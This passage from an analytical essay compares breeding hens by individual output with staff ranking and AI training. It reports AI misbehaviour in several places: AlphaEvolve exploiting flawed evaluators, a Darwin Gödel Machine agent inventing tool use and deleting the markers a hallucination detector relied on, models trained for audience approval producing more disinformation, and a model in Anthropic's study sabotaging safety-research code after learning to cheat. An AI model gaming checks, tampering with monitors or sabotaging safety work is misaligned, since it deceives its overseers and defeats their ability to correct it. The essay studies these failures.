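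The reply describes people learning, which is not what happened to the hens. Ranking staff can change a company by changing who works there, through dismissals and hiring, or by leading people to adapt to a measure they know about.

Dismissing the lowest-rated employees is a weaker form of selection than it looks. If ratings follow a bell curve, removing the bottom 15 per cent raises the average rating of the remaining staff by about 0.27 standard deviations. If ruthlessness correlated with ratings at 0.3, average ruthlessness would rise by only 0.08 standard deviations. The replacements also aren't the remaining employees' offspring, so the change doesn't compound over generations as it does in a flock.

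Hiring could matter more, because a reputation for harsh ranking affects who applies. Steve Kean, an Enron executive vice president, told Greenwald that the system "attracts hard drivers". He meant it as praise, but a company could also fill a trading floor with aggressive people this way, without dismissing anyone.

Employees can adapt to a rating scheme within a single review period, without any turnover. Greenwald describes an employee under forced ranking who reasons that if he helps a colleague, the colleague will get a better rank than he will. This is the familiar form of Goodhart's law. Adaptation could explain the locked computers at Enron, but so could the company having hired suspicious people. The difference matters to a manager who wants to undo the damage, because a new rating scheme can change the behaviour of people who were only adapting but won't remove people who were ruthless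 when they arrived.

Johannes Berger, Christine Harbring and Dirk Sliwka studied adaptation separately in a laboratory experiment, *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution* (2013). Participants did real work, and supervisors' ratings determined their bonuses. Some supervisors could rate as they liked, while others had to give a fixed spread of grades. Forced grades raised productivity by about 6 to 12 per cent, although the effect was less clear among people who had first worked under free ratings. When workers could easily sabotage each other, forced grades did harm instead.

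Nobody in the experiment lost a job to a better-ranked rival, so selection can't explain the result. The commenter was therefore right that incentives alone can produce trouble like Enron's. But competition became harmful under much the same condition as in Griffing's model, when workers could lower each other's scores. It raised output when they could affect only their own, like hens in single cages.

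The size of the group in which a company ranks people should matter too. Edward Jensen, a partner at the consulting firm Accenture, told Greenwald that managers should rank the members of a five-person team within a larger pool instead of only against each other. The example of the invented hens suggests another reason to do this. Individuals gain most from harming their neighbours when those neighbours are their main competitors, and in a large pool they can't reach most of their competitors to harm them.

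### Selecting people by their groups

Yudkowsky returned to the hens in April 2009 with *Selecting Rationalist Groups*, a post in *The Craft and the Community*, his series on building communities that practise better reasoning. He argues that an institution's performance is more directly the sum of its groups than of its individuals, and proposes looking for people with "a statistical tendency to belong to high-performing groups".

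In Griffing's terms, this estimates a person's total contribution. If someone works in many teams with different colleagues, the colleagues' effects average out, leaving the person's own output plus their effect on everyone else's. But with teams of five and colleagues assigned at random, a person would have to work in four different teams before their own contribution explained half of the variation in their average team score, and in more once luck is counted.

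In real workplaces, strong teams choose their members rather than getting them at random, so a person who adds little can build up an excellent record by joining them. A breeder avoids this by deciding which hens share a cage. One reader, commenting on *Seq Rerun Selecting Rationalist Groups*, suggested that a school of rationality should hold contests between small groups instead of individuals, to measure cooperation as well. If the organisers reshuffled the groups between contests, they could also learn which members made their groups better.

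## What the lesson says about AI systems

Near the end of *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You*, Yudkowsky discusses evolutionary algorithms, programs that vary a design at random, score the results and keep the best. He grants that they have produced a radio antenna better than a human design. But he thinks they only sometimes match people at "breeding a design with 57 elements", and that they fail on larger designs because the number of possibilities grows exponentially. If each of 57 elements can take ten values, there are 10<sup>57</sup> designs, and each extra element multiplies that number by ten. He adds that these algorithms rarely beat simpler methods such as beam search, which extends a fixed number of the most promising partial solutions. He is thankful for this weakness because he thinks fast and powerful selection would be terrifying.

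### How strong a few generations of selection are

Information theory sets a limit on what selection can do. If a breeder keeps a fraction p of the candidates, selection in that generation supplies at most

log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) bits

where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. Keeping the top 10 per cent supplies at most 3.3 bits. Dropping the bottom 10 per cent, as Yudkowsky says Enron did, supplies at most 0.15, so a company would need 22 such rounds to match one round of keeping only the top tenth. Real selection falls short of these limits, because luck affects scores and offspring inherit only some of what made their parents succeed.

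The post's example is "10% selection for 10 generations". If this means keeping the top tenth, selection supplies at most 33 bits in total. Specifying the 57-element design takes 189 bits, so ten generations could specify about ten of its elements. If the phrase instead means dropping the bottom tenth, the total is 1.5 bits, which is too little to specify one element.

The evolutionary biologist who mentioned small-plot trials also objected that Yudkowsky overemphasized how slow evolution is. Multicellular life took most of 3.85 billion years to appear, but the commenter thought this mainly reflected a lack of selection for it. Simple multicellular forms can evolve quickly under strong selection in the laboratory. Another commenter described how microbiologists get bacteria that mutate a hundred times faster than normal. They put a huge population through four treatments that each kill nearly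 every cell, and the fast mutators go from about one in a hundred million to common, which is roughly 27 bits in four rounds.

The bacteria don't refute Yudkowsky, because selection only favored fast mutators that were already in the population. Since 2007, AI has changed most in its supply of variants.

### When a language model proposes the variants

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) evolves computer programs, using a language model in place of random mutation. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) describe the process in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. A user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs each candidate and scores it. The language model reads some of the better programs and writes altered versions. The evaluator scores these, and the best become parents. The language model doesn't change, as *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz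 Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out, so this is selection among candidates.

AlphaEvolve can work on programs hundreds of lines long and needs thousands of proposals, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, evolved 10 to 20 lines and used millions. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in most cases and found a better one in several. Usually they evolved programs that search for a solution, so that one compute-intensive call to the language model could start a search through millions of candidates that took little compute.

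By May 2026, Google had integrated a circuit proposed by AlphaEvolve into its next generation of AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's progress report *AlphaEvolve* (2026). That July, Google made the system available to all its cloud customers, as Beyer (2026) announced in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*.

Yudkowsky's limit of about 57 elements therefore no longer describes what evolutionary search can do. His reasoning may still be sound, since it concerned blind variation. A language model trained on a vast amount of human code rarely proposes nonsense, so the search can skip almost all of the 10<sup>57</sup> possibilities.

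It isn't clear how much the evolutionary part contributes. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records for fitting circles into a shape, at a cost of $28, using a single script that kept only its current best candidate rather than a population. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit by Yang and Shi of 27 systems that improve code or settings for recommending and ranking content. None of the developers had compared their system with a random search on the same budget. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the evolution helped or the model would have found the same answers by guessing repeatedly.

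The post's warning about proxies has held up better than its estimate of selection's power. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. For example, some problems require a function that is never negative, and an evaluator that checks only a finite set of points can miss where the function drops below zero between those points. This is reward hacking, where an AI system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

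Writing a good evaluator can take much longer than running the search. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem within a few hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### Coding agents bred by benchmark score

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied selection to AI agents in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They started with one coding agent, made up of a fixed language model and a small program that let it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent read its test logs, proposed an improvement and wrote it into a copy of its code. The new agent joined the archive if it could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

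After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks the researchers used from SWE-bench, a test based on real software repairs, up from 20 per cent at the start. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

The scores alone supplied little information. If each of the 80 new agents had settled one yes-or-no question, the total would have been 80 bits, or about ten characters of text. The changes included new editing tools and a routine for making several attempts and choosing the best. Most of that design must have come from the language model and from the logs. The logs showed why a parent agent had failed, which is information a breeder doesn't get from counting a hen's eggs.

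Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the gains held outside the environment where the agents were selected. Gains from breeding hens in single cages had not carried over in this way. The agent bred on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about double the starting agent's 14.2. The agent bred on Polyglot scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, up from 20. With a newer language model, the SWE-bench agent solved 59.5 per cent of tasks, while the starting agent with the same model solved 19 per cent. So selection on a proxy produced agents that were better at programming, much as breeding for individual milk yield produced cows that gave more milk.

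In a smaller experiment in the same paper, the language model sometimes wrote as if it had used a tool and made up the results. The researchers tried to breed agents that would not do this, using a score that depended on markers in the agents' records. One agent reached 1.67 out of 2 by reducing the problem. Another got a perfect 2 after only two modifications, while still inventing tool use. It had removed the markers that the detector relied on, although its instructions said to leave them alone.

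Anyone breeding from the top scorer would have chosen the second agent. The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they found this kind of cheating was more common when they left that code visible. They caught this case by reading the code changes.

The score is also a flawed guide to breeding because an agent that solves many tasks may still be poor at improving its own code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* assumes that the two abilities go together. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine uses a measure based on an agent's whole line of descent. Poultry breeders similarly judged a cockerel by his daughters.

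### Models that compete for an audience

The experiment in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) is closer to the post's hens, because each message had to beat a rival. El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or news stories, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated readers, each a language model playing a character, chose between them. El and Zou trained the model on the message that most readers preferred and discarded the other. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

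Choosing one of two messages supplies at most one bit, so a full round of training supplied up to about 1,000 bits. That is about thirty times the most that ten generations of keeping the top tenth could supply.

The trained models beat the originals in nearly every comparison, usually by a few percentage points. Another language model checked the messages for harmful content, which increased in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm. Qwen gained 7.5 points on social media, while the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent.

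Other changes were small. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent, and its disinformation on social media fell even though its posts became more popular. The paper's abstract pairs some gains from one training run with harms from another, which makes those trade-offs look neater than they were. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers defined by age, income and similar facts, on average populism and misleading pitches still rose, election disinformation did not change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

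| | Hens in the post's story | Models in *Moloch's Bargain* |
|---|---|---|
| What the selector keeps | The hen with the most eggs | The message most readers prefer |
| Competitors | Her cage mates | Another message about the same subject |
| Shortcut | Pecking other hens | False or inflammatory claims |
| Who bears the harm | The competitors | The readers and the public |
| How the trait spreads | Through genes | Through changes to the model's weights |

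A bullying hen lowers her cage's egg total, but a deceived buyer's loss doesn't appear in any seller's figures, so selecting groups of sellers by their combined sales would not remove false claims. Removing them would require changing the criterion, for instance by using readers who can check the facts. El and Zou suggest that real users might punish invented claims in a way their simulated readers could not. In the one test with people, however, participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons.

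The competition is also zero-sum, like a fight between two hens. If every seller trained a model this way, their odds against each other would return to about even, but any extra false claims would remain.

It is uncertain whether the training selected *for* falsehood, in Sober's sense. Qwen's misleading sales pitches became more common although its sales barely improved, so the misleading claims may have just accompanied a more confident style. El and Zou could test this by removing the false statements from winning messages and asking the readers to choose again.

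### Two claims about training

In the cases so far, training or selection rewarded the measured score, whatever the designers intended. In "You Don't Get What You Train For", the fourth chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a trained system may end up with aims that match neither the designers' intent nor the score.

This is consistent with the comment that artificial evolution gives people exactly what their fitness function selects for. The commenter was describing which behaviour becomes common during training, while the chapter is about what the system is trying to do when it behaves that way. A sales model might aim to be chosen, to please the reader or to sound confident. If all three aims lead to the same winning pitches, they get the same score, which gives training no basis for favouring one aim. The difference would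 show only in new conditions, such as with a reader who dislikes confident sellers.

*Thou Art Godshatter*, another of Yudkowsky's 2007 posts, makes this argument about people. Natural selection has a single criterion, how well an organism's genes spread, yet nobody had an explicit concept of it before the twentieth century. Animals could not foresee that eating fat now would help them raise young next year, so selection produced brains that found fatty food, sex, status and much else rewarding because they had tended to help genes spread. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get these rewards. People later invented contraception, which lets them enjoy sex without having children.

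Both claims hold for humans. Selection favoured whatever spread genes in the ancestral environment, and it produced people who care about other things. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gave the similar example of a taste for sugar and fat, which once led people to eat well and now leads them to eat Oreos.

Training would remove wrong aims that lowered the score during training, but aims that do harm only later would survive, as the taste for sugar did. This answers an obvious objection listed in *Resources for Chapter 4*, on the book's website, that training would remove the wrong aims because they would be a disadvantage.

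The two claims require different precautions. A better evaluator would have caught the agent that removed its markers, whether or not the agent wanted a high score. A perfect score in training doesn't rule out a mismatch in aims, so developers would also need to test systems in unfamiliar conditions or examine how they work inside.

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, published evidence in November 2025 that rewarding a shortcut can also produce behaviour that was not rewarded. Its researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from the company's real training process where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave more in tests of unrelated misconduct. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12 per cent of the time.

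In Sober's terms, there was selection *for* cheating but only selection *of* sabotage. The researchers also broke the link between the two by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but most of the other misconduct did not appear. This resembles a breeder separating two linked genes, and it suggests that what the model learned depended partly on what cheating meant in context. The study doesn't show that the model acquired a stable goal of its own.

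### Is evolution a fair comparison?

Developers train most neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts one network rather than selecting from a population. A computer calculates how a small change to each of the network's weights, often billions of them, would affect the error, then adjusts them all together. The limit of log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) bits doesn't apply, because each step uses a separate number for every weight. Training can therefore shape a network in far more detail than breeding can shape a hen. The slowness of selection that reassured Yudkowsky in 2007 is no reason for reassurance about gradient descent, but the same precision might let developers instil the aims they want.

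In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope argues that human evolution had an unusual structure. Evolution shaped genes, and each brain then learned for itself and died, taking most of its knowledge with it. AI developers train one large model directly instead of spreading their computing power over millions of short-lived learners. In earlier work, Pope and Alex Turner, another AI researcher, argued that how people form values within a lifetime is a better guide to AI than how evolution formed people. On this view, someone who likes ice cream has learned from a reward they actually received, so the example doesn't show training going astray.

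Zack M. Davis presents the dispute as a dialogue in *The Standard Analogy* (2024). Its optimist, Simplicia, asks why anyone would declare AI alignment hopeless because of a comparison with evolution, "which is just not the same thing as ML training". She thinks progress will come from detailed knowledge of how networks behave, such as why very deep networks were once hard to train.

The objection succeeds against anyone who uses evolution to estimate how likely AI training is to fail. One species is very little evidence, and evolution differs from gradient descent in ways that plainly matter. But the claim about aims does not depend on evolution. It requires only that several aims produce the same behaviour in training, which can happen however the weights change. Human evolution is one example of the problem and does not show how often it occurs.

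The differences don't all favour the optimists, either. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also on the book's website, argues that love and friendship depended on features of human evolution that gradient descent lacks. Current AI systems learn by imitating human text and solving artificial problems, without having to find mates or live in a tribe. If the argument is right, a weaker analogy between evolution and AI training makes AI systems less likely to come to care about people. Imitating human text may make them more likely to, though, since that text is full of human values.

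Another reply to the book, *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, proposes a comparison that Yudkowsky had used in 2007. Nobody directs natural selection, but a breeder chooses the criterion, watches the results and can change course, as AI developers can. This gives some reason for hope, because Muir's hens became far less deadly to each other once he changed how he selected them. But a breeder can correct only the problems he notices, and trimming hens' beaks can hide how aggressive they are.
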